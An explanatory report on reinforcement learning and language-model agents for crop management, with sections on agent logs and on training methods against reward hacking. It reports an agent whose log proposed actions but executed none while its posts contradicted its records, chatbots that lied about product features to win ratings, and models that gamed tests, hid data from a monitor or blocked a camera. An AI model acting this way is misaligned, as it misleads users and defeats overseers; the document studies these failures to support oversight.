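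The controller still has to estimate the return of each action before it can choose between them. Temporal-difference learning does this by correcting each estimate with the next one. In its best-known form, Q-learning, Q(s,a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the program adjusts the estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

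Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and α sets the size of the correction. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse things look one day later than the program predicted.

Suppose again that the harvest is worth 1,000, with γ = 0.99, full corrections (α = 1) and every estimate starting at zero. In the first simulated season, only the estimate for harvest day changes, to 1,000. In the second, the estimate for the day before becomes 990. The value moves back one day per season, so it takes 151 seasons to reach the day of planting. Changeable weather calls for smaller corrections, so learning takes even longer. Deep Q-networks, one of the two methods that Balderas and colleagues compared, replace the table of estimates with a neural network and reuse stored steps from earlier seasons, so they need fewer new steps.

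Eligibility traces speed this up by correcting many earlier estimates at once. Each action leaves a trace that starts at 1 and is multiplied each day by γλ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. When a temporal-difference error occurs, the program corrects every earlier estimate in proportion to its trace. Only the latest estimate changes if λ is 0, whereas if λ is 1, an error at harvest also corrects the estimate for that season's planting decision, reduced only by the discount.

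Yang's training method uses the same weighting, with λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99. At those settings, a surprise at harvest has 16% of its full effect on an action taken 30 days earlier and about 0.01% on one taken 150 days earlier. Credit for actions early in the season therefore depends on the slow day-by-day route. Raising λ would shorten that route, but each action would then also receive credit or blame for everything else that happened that season, such as a dry July.

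A simulator also allows a much more direct test, one that is impossible in a real field. An engineer can run the same season twice, with identical weather, and leave out the April dose the second time. The difference in yield is the model's estimate of that dose's effect.

### Intermediate rewards

Reward shaping, which adds rewards before the harvest, can change the controller's goal, as it did in the simulated lettuce greenhouse. Suppose a designer adds 2 points to the reward for every day that the leaves are dark green. An extra dose of nitrogen subtracts 100 points for its cost, adds 50 for extra grain, and adds 120 by keeping the leaves green for 60 more days. The reward rises by 70, although the dose actually loses 50. A controller trained on this reward will over-fertilise to keep the leaves green.

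Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by paying for changes in condition. The designer gives every state a score Φ, the potential, and adds this amount to the reward at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a season of T steps, nearly all these terms cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). If the potential is zero once the season has ended, only −Φ(first state) is left. The controller can't change that amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Suppose that in the example there is no discount, and green leaves have a potential of 120 and pale ones zero. The controller receives 120 points when the leaves turn green but loses them by the end of the season, so the extra dose still loses it 50 points.

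The guarantee holds only if the potential depends on the state of the field and not on the action just taken, the discount matches the one used in training, and the potential returns to zero at the end. If a designer forgets the last condition, the controller receives a permanent bonus for leaves still green at harvest.

Another safeguard is to remove the bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations before training ends. Yang kept this bonus at full weight for the first 30% of training, then reduced it to zero by the 70% mark, so the rest of training used only the real reward.

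The harvest reward can also be divided among earlier steps. In one of the rewards that Baja and colleagues tested, the simulator grows a second, unfertilised crop in the same weather. Each week the controller receives the difference in grain growth between the two crops, minus ten points per kilogram of nitrogen applied. Without discounting, the weekly rewards add up to exactly the same total as a single reward at harvest.

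RUDDER, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", learns such a division from data. It trains a second neural network to forecast the season's total reward from what has happened so far, and rewards the controller each day by the change in that forecast. Suppose the forecast is 1,000 at sowing, rises to 1,150 after the April dose, and falls to 1,050 when the controller fails to water in a dry June. RUDDER immediately rewards the dose with 150 and penalises the missed watering by 100. A correction at the end makes up for any remaining error in the forecast, so the total reward stays the same and, without discounting, so does the best policy. The method depends on how well the forecasting network has learned which events matter. A wet week also raises the forecast, and the action taken that week gets credit for the rain until enough seasons have passed for such luck to average out.

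Baja and colleagues, Ding and Yang all used a more standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small, limited steps.

A reward given only at harvest can still lead a controller to fertilise badly. Baja and colleagues wanted a policy with good nitrogen use efficiency, the nitrogen in the harvested grain divided by the nitrogen that entered the field. European guidelines put the desirable range at 0.5 to 0.9, since a lower figure means waste and a higher one means the crop is depleting the soil. In early experiments, the controllers held back fertiliser for most of the season and then spread some just before harvest. Such a late dose does almost nothing for the crop, but it presumably brought the ratio back into the desired range. Baja and colleagues then limited the controllers to at most four applications a season, with none after flowering.

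### What the policies learned in simulation

The choice of reward greatly changed how much fertiliser the policies applied but had very little effect on how much money they made. Baja and colleagues trained policies on four rewards and tested them on 39 years of Dutch weather. They compared these policies with a fixed schedule of three doses, which represents normal farm practice, and with a plan optimised for each year with full knowledge of that year's weather. The figures are medians per hectare, and the surplus is the nitrogen that entered the field minus the nitrogen in the grain.

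| Policy | Nitrogen applied (kg) | Yield (tonnes) | Nitrogen surplus (kg) | Profit (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for nitrogen efficiency | 190 | 9.43 | 27 | 1,440 |
| Rewarded for growth over an unfertilised crop | 210 | 9.61 | 50 | 1,460 |
| Rewarded for yield, penalised for leaching | 140 | 9.05 | −11 | 1,390 |
| Rewarded for profit | 290 | 9.93 | 120 | 1,490 |
| Fixed schedule | 220 | 9.61 | 53 | 1,490 |
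| Plan with perfect foresight | 202 | 9.73 | 40 | 1,490 |

The policy trained on profit used the most nitrogen because of the prices in its reward. A kilogram of nitrogen costs about €0.20 and a kilogram of wheat sells for about €0.18, so an extra kilogram of nitrogen pays for itself if it adds only 1.1 kg of grain. Under the reward based on an unfertilised crop, it must add 10 kg. Baja and colleagues had also tried to keep the profit policy's nitrogen surplus between 0 and 40 kg by adding a constraint during training. The constraint failed because the network that predicted violations was inaccurate, and the median surplus reached 120 kg.

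The profit policy earned no more than the fixed schedule, despite using extra nitrogen. The efficiency policy is easier to justify. It used 30 kg less nitrogen than the schedule and produced about 0.15 tonnes less grain, though in 10 of the 39 years it removed more nitrogen from the soil than the guidelines allow.

Turchetta, Corinzia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Long-Term Crop Management Strategies with CyclesGym*, report much larger gains for maize in Pennsylvania. Over five simulated years, their learned policy earned $2,030 per hectare a year, against $1,570 for a schedule based on the state's fertiliser advice. They note that official advice also considers the environment, which their reward ignored. They also trained a policy that could see only the date and how much nitrogen it had already applied. It earned $1,990, so more than 90% of the gain came from a better fixed schedule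 rather than from responding to the crop. A farmer could check such a schedule before using it.

In the same experiments, a policy trained on single seasons earned $2,050 in one season but averaged only $1,740 when it ran for five years in a row. Single-season training doesn't reward a policy for leaving the soil in good condition for the next year. If a controller will run for years, an overseer should ask whether its simulated training also covered consecutive years.

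### Where simulated and real crops differ

A simulator with little average error can still overestimate the performance of a policy trained in it, because training tends to select policies whose simulated results are too high. If 100 policies would do equally well in a real field, and the simulated result for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5%, the policy that scores best in the simulator will look about 12.5% better than it is. The effect is smaller for real policies because they resemble each other and their errors are related, but some of the gain seen in simulation is still likely to disappear in the field.

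Some errors lie in the form of the model, meaning the equations themselves. To train the almond controller, Ding used a straight-line formula for the water around the roots:

tomorrow's water = c₁ × today's water + c₂ × (irrigation + rain) + c₃ × evaporation + b

For the two trees whose results Ding reports, the formula explained more than 98% of the variation in two months of measurements. Much of that success comes from soil moisture usually changing little from one day to the next. The formula also assumes that drainage rises in proportion to the water already in the soil. If that assumption fails in a heavy storm, adjusting the formula's four constants can't correct the error.

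Fitted parameters can be wrong even when the equations are right. In a crop-planning experiment by Turchetta and colleagues, the controller planted soybeans around the beginning of April, the earliest date allowed, to give the crop a longer season. Frost can kill soybeans sown that early, but it never did in the simulations. The team suspects that one parameter for cold damage was set too low. A farmer who followed the policy might lose the crop in the first cold spring.

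Weather and sensors cause a different sort of error, in which the model may describe the crop correctly but the controller gets misleading or incomplete information. In the simulated season of 2020, extreme rain fell on the day the wheat flowered and interfered with its nitrogen uptake. Baja and colleagues' efficiency policy had already applied all of its 190 kg. It received no weather forecast, so it could not account for the rain in advance.

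Other causes of crop loss are missing from the model altogether. Standard WOFOST does not include pests or diseases. Heavily fertilised wheat is more prone to mildew and to falling over in the wind, but a policy that applies 290 kg of nitrogen is not penalised for either in simulation. The model may also be inaccurate for a new variety, because its parameters describe the varieties in past experiments. According to *Reinforcement Learning-Based Agricultural Fertilization and Irrigation Considering N2O Emissions* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), DSSAT calculates how much nitrate leaches into groundwater but not how much nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas, escapes into the air. Reducing one can increase the other. Wang and colleagues added a separate statistical model for the gas, built from few measurements, and trained policies that lowered emissions without reducing yields, again in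 simulation.

### Calibration, randomisation and multiple models

Calibration adjusts a model's parameters until its output matches records from real fields. Solow and colleagues did this for grapevines, using 6 to 15 years of records for each variety. They fitted seven parameters that determine when the buds open, the vine flowers and the grapes begin to ripen. Across the ten varieties they report, the average error for bud opening was 4.4 days, compared with 6.0 days for the best earlier method. For the start of ripening, it was 7.4 days, slightly worse than the earlier method's 7.2. The combined error for all three stages fell by 10%.

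These results concern timing, and a model that predicts bud break well may still be wrong about the effect of fertiliser. Calibration also can't correct for a cause the model leaves out. If disease reduced the recorded yields, fitting the model to them may make the simulated crop respond too little to nitrogen, and the model will then lead to bad advice in a healthy year. Records from fields that all received about 200 kg of nitrogen are weak evidence of what would happen at 290 kg, an amount a learned policy may apply.

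Domain randomisation takes the opposite approach and trains the policy on many versions of the simulator. WOFOSTGym can add random errors to the crop model's parameters, mix crops and soils, and draw on many years of past weather. Researchers hope that a policy that copes with all of these will also cope with the real field.

Baja and colleagues varied the weather and the amount of nitrogen in the soil at sowing, but trained on a single Dutch soil. The efficiency policy then did well when the soil started with unusually little or unusually much nitrogen. This was an easy test because most of the extra nitrogen leached away early in the season, so the right dose barely changed, and the policy applied about 190 kg in both cases. The policy did worse on sandy soil, where yields were 7.73 tonnes per hectare and earnings were €1,190, compared with 8.54 tonnes and €1,300 under the fixed schedule,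 although it left a smaller nitrogen surplus. Training on many soils might have helped, but designers can only include variation they know about, and randomising a model's parameters cannot add something the model leaves out, such as mildew.

An ensemble of crop models can reveal errors in the equations, because different teams have written different equations for the same crop. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used three crop models. Their policy is a small language model that reads the field's condition and the permitted actions as text, so it can run in any of the simulators without being rebuilt. They trained it in one simulator and tested it on maize in all three. They scored its performance on a scale where 0 means no better than applying nothing and 1 matches a schedule written from standard agronomic advice.

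| Tested in | Before training | Trained in a different simulator | Trained in the same simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOFOST | 2.33 | 2.13 (DSSAT), 1.94 (Cycles) | 2.99 |
| Cycles | 0.98 | 0.89 (WOFOST), 0.85 (DSSAT) | 1.08 |
| DSSAT | 0.00 | 0.45 (WOFOST), 0.31 (Cycles) | 0.94 |

In four of the six transfers between simulators, the trained policy did worse than the untrained model. The other two, both into DSSAT, looked like successes partly because the untrained model scored zero there, having never given its answers in the required format. Gui and colleagues caution that the simulators also differ in their readings, units, sites and weather, so differences in their equations may not be the main cause of the failures. Still, if a policy can't transfer from one maize simulator to another, there is little reason to expect it to work on real maize.

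Training in all three simulators at once helped only partly. Gui and colleagues trained one policy on various combinations of simulator, permitted actions and goal, then tested it on combinations it had not seen. On DSSAT, it achieved 86% of the gain of a policy trained for that exact task. On the WOFOST and Cycles profit tasks, it did worse than the untrained model.

An ensemble of crop models may be more useful to an overseer for testing a policy than for training it. If a policy beats normal practice in one model and does worse in another, at least one model is wrong, and the policy shouldn't be used in a field until somebody finds out which. Fisheries scientists similarly test quota rules on many simulated fish stocks. Agreement between crop models is limited evidence that a policy works, since they may all leave out the same pests.

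### Faulty readings and the cost of better ones

Yang measured how much worse a maize policy trained on perfect readings performs when the readings contain errors. The errors affected only the readings the controller received, not the simulated weather or soil. Each result is an average over five training runs.

| Reading | Size of error | Loss of economic return | Loss of yield |
|---|---|---|---|
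| Temperature | ±2 °C | 11.9% | 9.2% |
| Rainfall | ±10% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| Soil moisture | ±0.02 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Sunlight | ±10% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Temperature probably matters most because crops develop faster in warm weather, so a controller with an inaccurate thermometer gets the crop's growth stage wrong. A thermometer that always reads too high could be worse than one with random errors, because random errors partly cancel over a season.

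Yang then added errors during training, starting with temperature. The resulting policy kept 94.4% of its performance under combined temperature and rainfall errors, compared with 80.0% for ordinary PPO. Three of five training runs failed to produce a stable policy when Yang applied every kind of error from the start, but none failed when training began with clean readings. These figures need some caution because the paper gives three failures out of five as 23% rather than 60%, and nobody else has repeated the tests.

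A policy can tolerate a slightly inaccurate moisture sensor much better than a missing one, so the low figure for soil moisture doesn't mean that a farm can do without the sensors. Yang's error of 0.02, or two percentage points of water in the soil, is small. Even the research-quality sensors that Ding bought for the almond trees have a rated accuracy of only ±3%. Gui and colleagues instead hid four readings that show whether the crop needs water or nutrients. Their policy then scored 0.94, compared with between 4.4 and 5.4 under other changes to the readings, and on average it did worse than the same model before training.

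Many simulated policies also depend on readings that few farms could afford. Baja and colleagues' policies received weekly readings of nitrate and ammonium in the soil and nitrogen in the grain, which would require repeated sampling and laboratory work. In Ding's trial, the equipment at each tree cost $295, including $250 for two moisture sensors.

One solution is to put a price on each crop measurement and let the policy decide when to measure as well as when to apply nitrogen. *To Measure or Not* (Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis, 2025) does this in a simulator. The trained policy measured around the critical stages of crop development, which fits what experts would consider sensible. An overseer can also check these decisions before harvest. For example, if the controller applies a large dose without measuring first, an agronomist can ask why.

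### Six almond trees for fifteen days

Very few researchers have tested learned fertiliser or irrigation policies outdoors. In 2025, Solow and colleagues wrote that the use of reinforcement learning on real farms was limited to crop monitoring and controlled settings such as greenhouses. The policies of Baja, Gui, Turchetta and Yang have run only in simulation, and Baja and Gui both name field trials as the next step.

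Ding's almond experiment is one of the exceptions. It used six young trees, about two metres tall, in two raised beds. Three controllers watered two trees each for 15 days. One was the learned policy, and another replaced the water lost from the soil and leaves the day before, as estimated from local weather station data. The third watered when a sensor showed that the soil was getting dry. Every tree had its own sprinkler and moisture sensors, so the controllers could work independently.

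The learned policy used 9.52% less water than the weather-based rule and 3.79% less than the sensor-based one. It also kept soil moisture above the minimum that growers use for almonds, whereas moisture under the sensor-based rule fell below it on four days.

Ding avoided most of the credit-assignment problem by rewarding the controller for soil moisture and water use, which it could measure the next day. But the trial included no almond harvest, so the case for the policy rests on the established link between soil moisture and yield. Two trees per controller are also too few to separate the effect of the controller from differences between trees. A controller can save water once by letting wet soil dry out towards the lower limit, and fifteen days are too short to distinguish this from a lasting saving, although a simulation of the whole season gave a similar saving of 10.21%.

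The fallback may be the most useful part for an overseer. Each night, before the sprinklers came on, the program used its soil model to predict the effect of the learned policy's decision. If the soil was predicted to become too dry, the weather-based rule took over until the next night. This happened on two of the 15 days, both much windier than the rest. In a simulated season, the policy let the soil become too dry on 21 days without the fallback and on none with it.

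The fallback relies on the same soil model used to train the policy, so an error in that model could cause errors in both. The published formula also adds up the shortfalls across all the trees, so a very wet tree could offset a dry one. Checking each tree separately against its own sensor would be safer and would require no extra resources.

The size of field trial needed depends on the claim. Turchetta and colleagues' policy earned 29% more than the schedule based on official advice. Even if profits varied by 20% between plots, detecting a gain that large would take only eight plots per arm by the usual sample-size formula, although the trial would have to run for five years to match the simulation. The wheat policy that saves 30 kg of nitrogen is much harder to check. The fertiliser bill would show the saving, but the predicted yield loss is only about 1.6%. With a 10% spread between plots,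 detecting that loss would take more than 600 plots per arm. A trial of ordinary size could show only that the loss is not several times larger than predicted.

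## Language-model agents put in charge of plants

A learned crop policy needs thousands of simulated harvests before anyone would let it control irrigation, but a language model can start the same day because its training text covered a great deal about growing plants. To turn it into a controller, a developer writes a program that runs the model at intervals, gives it the latest readings and messages, and carries out the actions it chooses. Developers call the model and this program together an agent.

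Between November 2025 and the end of 2026, enthusiasts put language-model agents in charge of a cornfield, a tomato plant and a vegetable bed. None of these demonstrations had a matching crop under ordinary care for comparison. They are still useful to an overseer, because a language-model agent can keep a decision log, a dated written record that explains each choice. The overseer can read it months before the harvest.

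### A cornfield run by email

According to *Can AI Grow Corn?* (Xu, 2026), the Proof of Corn project began after the investor Fred Wilson argued that AI could write code but couldn't affect the physical world. The entrepreneur Seth Goldstein responded in January 2026 by setting up "Farmer Fred", an agent that runs on Anthropic's language model Claude. The agent has no machinery and works mainly by email. Its task was to organise enough farmers, truckers and market staff to sell sweet corn at the Union Square Greenmarket in New York by 2 August.

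Joseph Nelson, of the computer-vision company Roboflow, also joined, as did his nephew Dan Nelson, who works the family farm in Iowa. The project's website described Fred as fully autonomous. When Xu wrote to the agent, it replied that Goldstein and the Nelsons were the real authorities, and it copied Goldstein and Joseph Nelson into every email.

Xu also found a failure without having to wait for a harvest. The agent had published Xu's email address on its website and promised three times to remove it, but Xu could still see traces of it on the page.

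The planting date was another early warning. Dan Nelson finished planting on 22 May, and the variety takes 80 days, so the corn would be ready around 10 August. For a sale on 2 August, it had to be planted by 14 May. By June the agent was working towards a harvest on 8 August, which might just have been possible in a warm summer.

No report of a harvest or a sale seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the log is the best evidence of how the agent performed.

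### Twelve days of Farmer Fred's log

The public log contains 50 entries from 4 June to the first minute of 16 June. The agent checked its inbox, its task list and the weather about every six hours. Forty-one entries are reports of completed checks, three are notes that nothing had changed since the last check, and six are automatic posts to the social network X.

In all 41 checks, the agent returned to a message from Dan Nelson, who had reported that planting was complete and asked about the agent's monitoring equipment. The agent repeatedly ranked this request as urgent. It listed three to five actions in 38 of the checks, about 140 in total, but every entry ends with "Executed: none".

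The agent might have been waiting for permission, but it marked only six of the 41 checks as needing approval. Perhaps it had no working connection for sending replies. The "Executed" field may also have been wrong and the emails sent, although the agent kept describing the request as unresolved. Goldstein could have settled the question in a few minutes by checking the sent-mail folder or phoning Dan Nelson.

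It isn't clear how often Nelson had asked. The agent reported new enquiries almost every day, but it may have been rereading one old email, because it had clearly lost track of time. On 5 June it put the delay at 14 days, and six hours later it called this the third day in a row. On 12 June its count rose from "5+" days to "8+" in eighteen hours, going up by one at each check, and two days later it was back to "5+".

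The posts contradicted the checks. On the morning of 12 June the agent noted that the corn had been in the ground for three weeks. Eleven seconds later it posted that the soil was still too cold and that the seeds were in its truck. All six posts in this period described planting as still to come. They gave the correct project day, so the posting routine probably received the date but not the planting record. Anyone following the project on X would have expected corn at the end of August or later.

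The agent did try to raise the alarm. On 10 June it decided to take the problem to what it called the "governance council", and marked the decision as needing approval. The next morning it made the same decision but marked it as not needing approval. Neither entry records any action. On 13 June the agent correctly wrote that its own decisions weren't resolving the problem, but this changed nothing either. Copying the human partners into every email didn't help, because the agent never sent an email about the problem.

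A cost-saving rule may have made matters worse. The program skipped the call to Claude if nothing had changed since the last check. This is sensible in a quiet week, but the inbox also stays unchanged when everyone ignores an urgent request. The program skipped a call under this rule on 8, 13 and 16 June.

A more worrying problem for the crop is that none of the entries contains an observation of the field. The agent often wrote that it was continuing its "post-planting monitoring", but it was only monitoring the weather. By 10 June it was noting that the corn should be emerging, but it couldn't tell whether any had. A photograph from Dan Nelson's phone would have given it more information about the crop than all 41 checks did.

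According to the log, the agent wrote about the corn during these twelve days but apparently did nothing to help it grow. If Nelson brought in a good crop in August, it would be due to his work and the rain, but an overseer who saw only that result might have concluded that the agent could farm.

### A tomato plant tended for 100 days

Martin DeVido, a web developer in Boise, Idaho, gave Claude control of a grow tent holding a tomato plant named Sol from 24 November 2025 to 4 March 2026. According to the online account *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, the rules barred DeVido from watering the plant or switching on the lamp, and the plant had six to eight ripe tomatoes at the end of the 100 days. Semafor reports that DeVido still plants the seedlings, so the claim of zero human intervention applies only to daily care.

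Every 15 to 30 minutes, Claude read the air temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide, soil moisture and leaf temperature. It could also look at the plant through a camera. Then it decided whether to run a lamp, a heat mat, two fans, a humidifier or a water pump. Buytaert's *Claude is growing a tomato plant* gives an example in which Claude compared readings from two soil probes and chose to add 200 ml of water.

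At that pace, 100 days contain between 4,800 and 9,600 cycles. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it can't hold all those readings. DeVido, writing as d33v33d0, explains in *CLAUDE + SOL* that Claude ends each cycle by using a "sleep" tool, where it enters how long to sleep and a summary of what it observed and did. The program then keeps the summary and drops the rest of the cycle from Claude's memory.

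A mistake in an agent's summary becomes part of the evidence for its later decisions. If Claude orders 200 ml of water, the pump jams, and the summary records that the plant received 200 ml, the next cycle starts from a false history. The soil probes would probably expose this error within hours, but others could last much longer. To check the summaries, an overseer should store the raw readings in a separate file that the agent can't edit or shorten.

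About a third of the way through, an error in the microcontroller, the small computer that operated the equipment, switched everything off. When Claude came back online, the plant was wilting in the dark in the middle of the day. Claude turned on the lamp, heat mat and fan and gave the plant emergency water, and the leaves recovered.

HortiDaily's *Experiment tests using AI to grow tomatoes without human involvement* describes an AI detecting a fault and quickly repairing it. But Claude's closing journal mentions 14 hours of darkness, or at least 28 missed cycles, though some of that darkness may have been an ordinary night. Even so, Claude could rescue the plant only after something else had brought Claude back.

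That may have been the "guardian daemon" listed in Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), the abstract of a talk by DeVido. The daemon was a background program for fail-safe recovery. It is unclear whether DeVido installed it before the crash or in response to it. The date of the crash is also uncertain, since the abstract gives day 30 and the longer account gives day 34.

A guardian needs no information about tomatoes. It can restart the system when a check-in is overdue, put the lamp on a simple timer, and message a person. For a slow process such as growing a plant, these crude measures are usually enough to prevent a disaster while somebody finds out what went wrong.

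Sol was a single plant in a sheltered tent, and AutonCorp, DeVido's company, has published no scientific paper about it. The company has since built eight growing pods that can run the same experiment in parallel, which would at least allow comparisons.

Good instruments can also cost more than the crop is worth. In *I gave an agent a lakehouse and control of my garden*, de la Torre (2026) describes setting up eleven sensors, a camera and an old phone so that an agent could water two square metres of winter vegetables. De la Torre calls the result a €60 lettuce in the article's subtitle.

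### Checks that need no harvest

Anyone who compared the agent's account with independent evidence could have seen most of the failures in these projects within a day. The thresholds below are suggestions, and a greenhouse in a heatwave would need much tighter ones.

| Check | Evidence from outside the agent | When to alert a person |
|---|---|---|
| Did the action happen? | Sent mail, a water meter, wetter soil after irrigation | Four checks in a row propose actions and execute none |
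| Do the agent's records agree? | The farmer's planting date, the public posts | Any statement contradicts a dated event |
| Did the agent answer the request? | A reply in the sender's inbox | Two days pass without a reply |
| Did the escalation reach a person? | An acknowledgement from a named person | Six hours pass without one |
| Is the agent still running? | The time of its last check-in | It misses two check-ins |

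In Farmer Fred's case, the first of these alarms would have gone off by midday on 5 June, ten days before the end of the log. Sol's crash would have triggered the last one within about an hour. A short program can apply most of these rules, so nobody has to read 41 nearly identical entries. The program should run separately from the agent, because otherwise the fault that stops the agent may stop the alarm too.

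Some alarms would be false. Rain-fed corn needs very little in June, so an agent could be right to do nothing and still trip the first rule if it kept proposing actions. Worse, an agent or its developer could satisfy the rule by executing something trivial. Sending Dan Nelson an acknowledgement every six hours, for example, would have kept the log tidy without providing any monitoring equipment.

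The checks also don't show whether an action was a good idea. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* reports on a farmer who used an AI-generated pesticide recipe and lost the crop, after months of successful advice. The farmer asked for a recipe, received one and applied it, so a log of the exchange could pass every check in the table. The earlier successes were poor evidence about a new chemical mixture. Reading the product labels might have prevented the loss. Spraying a single row and waiting a week or two might also have prevented it, since crops often show chemical damage long before harvest.

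Slow mistakes are even harder to catch. If an agent orders 10% too little nitrogen for wheat, every dose is applied as ordered, the records match, and the field looks healthy. To catch the mistake before August, someone has to judge the decision itself. Ought's argument for inspecting the steps of a long task instead of waiting for its result applies directly here, but it depends on the inspector being able to recognise a bad step.

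### Feedback after simulated consequences

Training also uses human judgement of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. They usually compare the answers before acting on any of them. If the answer is advice, their ratings reflect how they expect it to turn out, and the model's wording can influence that expectation.

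Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how badly this can go. They trained chatbots to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation the customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The chatbot could see the true features and the customer could not. Liang and colleagues then scored what the customer's choice was actually worth:

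- 0 if the customer chose nothing
- −1 if the chosen option failed the customer's requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid

A customer who pays $1,000 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $800 scores 0.8.

The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, stood in for the human evaluator. For each kind of advice, the team collected 11,000 comparisons between answers and used 10,000 of them for training. When the shopping chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, its satisfaction scores rose steadily, but the true value of the customers' choices fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the customer wanted an 8K screen, and the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three televisions had one.

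The proposed remedy is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. After the conversation, a language model acting as a "world model" simulates what the customer does and what happens next. For example, the customer might buy the television and find that it isn't 8K. The evaluator rates the advice only after this simulation. With RLHS, the true value rose during training and ended up positive, and the chatbot in the example said that none of the televisions had an 8K screen. Participants in an online study also made better choices with the RLHS chatbot and were more satisfied with it.

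A small calculation shows why the timing matters. Suppose that buying a television is worth 1 if it has the right screen and −1 if it doesn't. A customer who believes that the screen is right with probability b expects a value of

b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1.

If the chatbot's claims raise b from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected value rises from −0.8 to 0.8, though the television hasn't changed. In RLHS, the value depends on the world model's probability p rather than on b. The world model doesn't take the conversation as input, so the chatbot can't raise p by exaggerating. This holds even if p is inaccurate, and Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot's own model of the world can therefore supply the simulated outcomes.

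The main objection is that the simulated consequences may be wrong even if they are independent of the conversation. If the world model gives p = 0.7 for a television that lacks the right screen, recommending it has a simulated value of 0.4, so the chatbot has a reason to recommend the television, though no reason to lie about it.

Shopping is an easy test of this because a table of product features gives the correct outcome, while the outcome of advice about a crop depends on weather, soil and disease. The simulator in which frost never killed early-sown soybeans would also have made advice to sow them in early April look good. An evaluator given that simulated harvest might judge the advice less accurately than one who remembered a cold spring.

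### Approval of one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take almost the opposite approach and rely on the overseer's forecast. They address reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not have wanted. Some hacks take several steps. An irrigation agent might move a soil sensor to a wetter spot in May and collect good moisture scores all summer while the rest of the field dries out. Moving the sensor earns no reward that day, but ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards, so it can still teach the agent to do this.

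MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts that link. It trains the agent to choose each action to maximise

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. This amounts to setting the discount factor to zero, so the agent learns to plan ahead only where the overseer's approval rewards it for doing so. In the irrigation example, moving the sensor would earn a reward only if the overseer thought it was a good idea.

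The method suits slow processes because the overseer gives approval when the agent acts. If a fertiliser dose costs 100 and an agronomist expects it to add 300 to the harvest, the agent receives a reward of −100 + 300 = 200 that day. Immediate approval also removes the credit assignment problem.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested MONA on three tasks designed to encourage multi-step hacks. In one, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for software and then wrote the software to pass them. The model was rewarded for making the tests valid and correct, but not for making them thorough. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, so a trivial program could pass them. This earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Over ten training runs for each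 method, the model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward and did much better on the held-back tests.

In another task, the model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to accept it. A monitor checked the rewritten text for mentions of the applicant's nationality, which was related to how the loans performed. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the nationality in code, but the MONA model did not. In the remaining task, a simple grid world, the agent scored by moving a block while a camera monitored it. Ordinary training taught the agent to obstruct the camera and score twice, while the agent trained with MONA scored once.

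MONA cannot prevent a hack that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues give flattery as an example, and they accept that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to make a human rater expect good results. The shopping chatbots learned to do this. One possible defence is to show the overseer a separate simulation before asking for approval, though the simulator's errors would also affect the approval.

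The main objection is that the agent can learn to plan only as well as the overseer can predict. If the agronomist believes that the fertiliser dose will add only 80, the agent receives −20 and learns not to apply it, however good the dose would have been. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation for future systems whose strategies people can't safely evaluate, but they don't recommend the method for today's systems.

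In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, even a rather noisy forecast from the overseer could work well, so the agronomist need not be right every time. Consistent errors are more serious. The agronomist could correct them by revising the scores after each harvest, but the experiments also showed that multi-step hacks can return if approval depends on the outcomes of the agent's own actions. It would be safer to base corrections on harvests from other farms or university trials, which the agent can't influence.

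Farmer Fred's log illustrates another difficulty with judging one step at a time. Most of the agent's decisions were sensible on their own. Dan Nelson's request deserved a reply, and a reviewer who saw only the latest entry would probably have approved it 41 times in a row. The reviewer therefore needs to see the outcome of the previous decision before approving the next one, and should approve the email the agent actually sent rather than its intention to send one.

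## Anaemia drugs dosed with a model of each patient

Staff in dialysis clinics approve each drug dose long before they can see its full effect. Some clinics now give staff a forecast from a computer model of the patient. Cheungpasitporn, Athavale and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming nephrology through artificial intelligence*, report that one such system, the Anemia Control Model, has been in use in more than 100 dialysis centres since 2013. Researchers have tested another such system in a randomised trial.

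Healthy kidneys release erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells. Failing kidneys release too little, so most dialysis patients become anaemic, meaning their blood contains too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Doctors treat them with iron and with drugs that act like the missing hormone. They usually aim for 10 to 11 or 10 to 12 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood (g/dl). Lower levels leave patients tired and strain the heart, and aiming for higher levels harmed patients in trials.

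### Why a dose looks too weak after four weeks

New red cells spend about two weeks in the bone marrow before they enter the blood, according to *Optimal EPO dosing in hemodialysis patients using a non-linear model predictive control* (Rogg, Fuertinger and colleagues, 2019). The cells then circulate for weeks or months, so haemoglobin keeps rising long after a change of dose.

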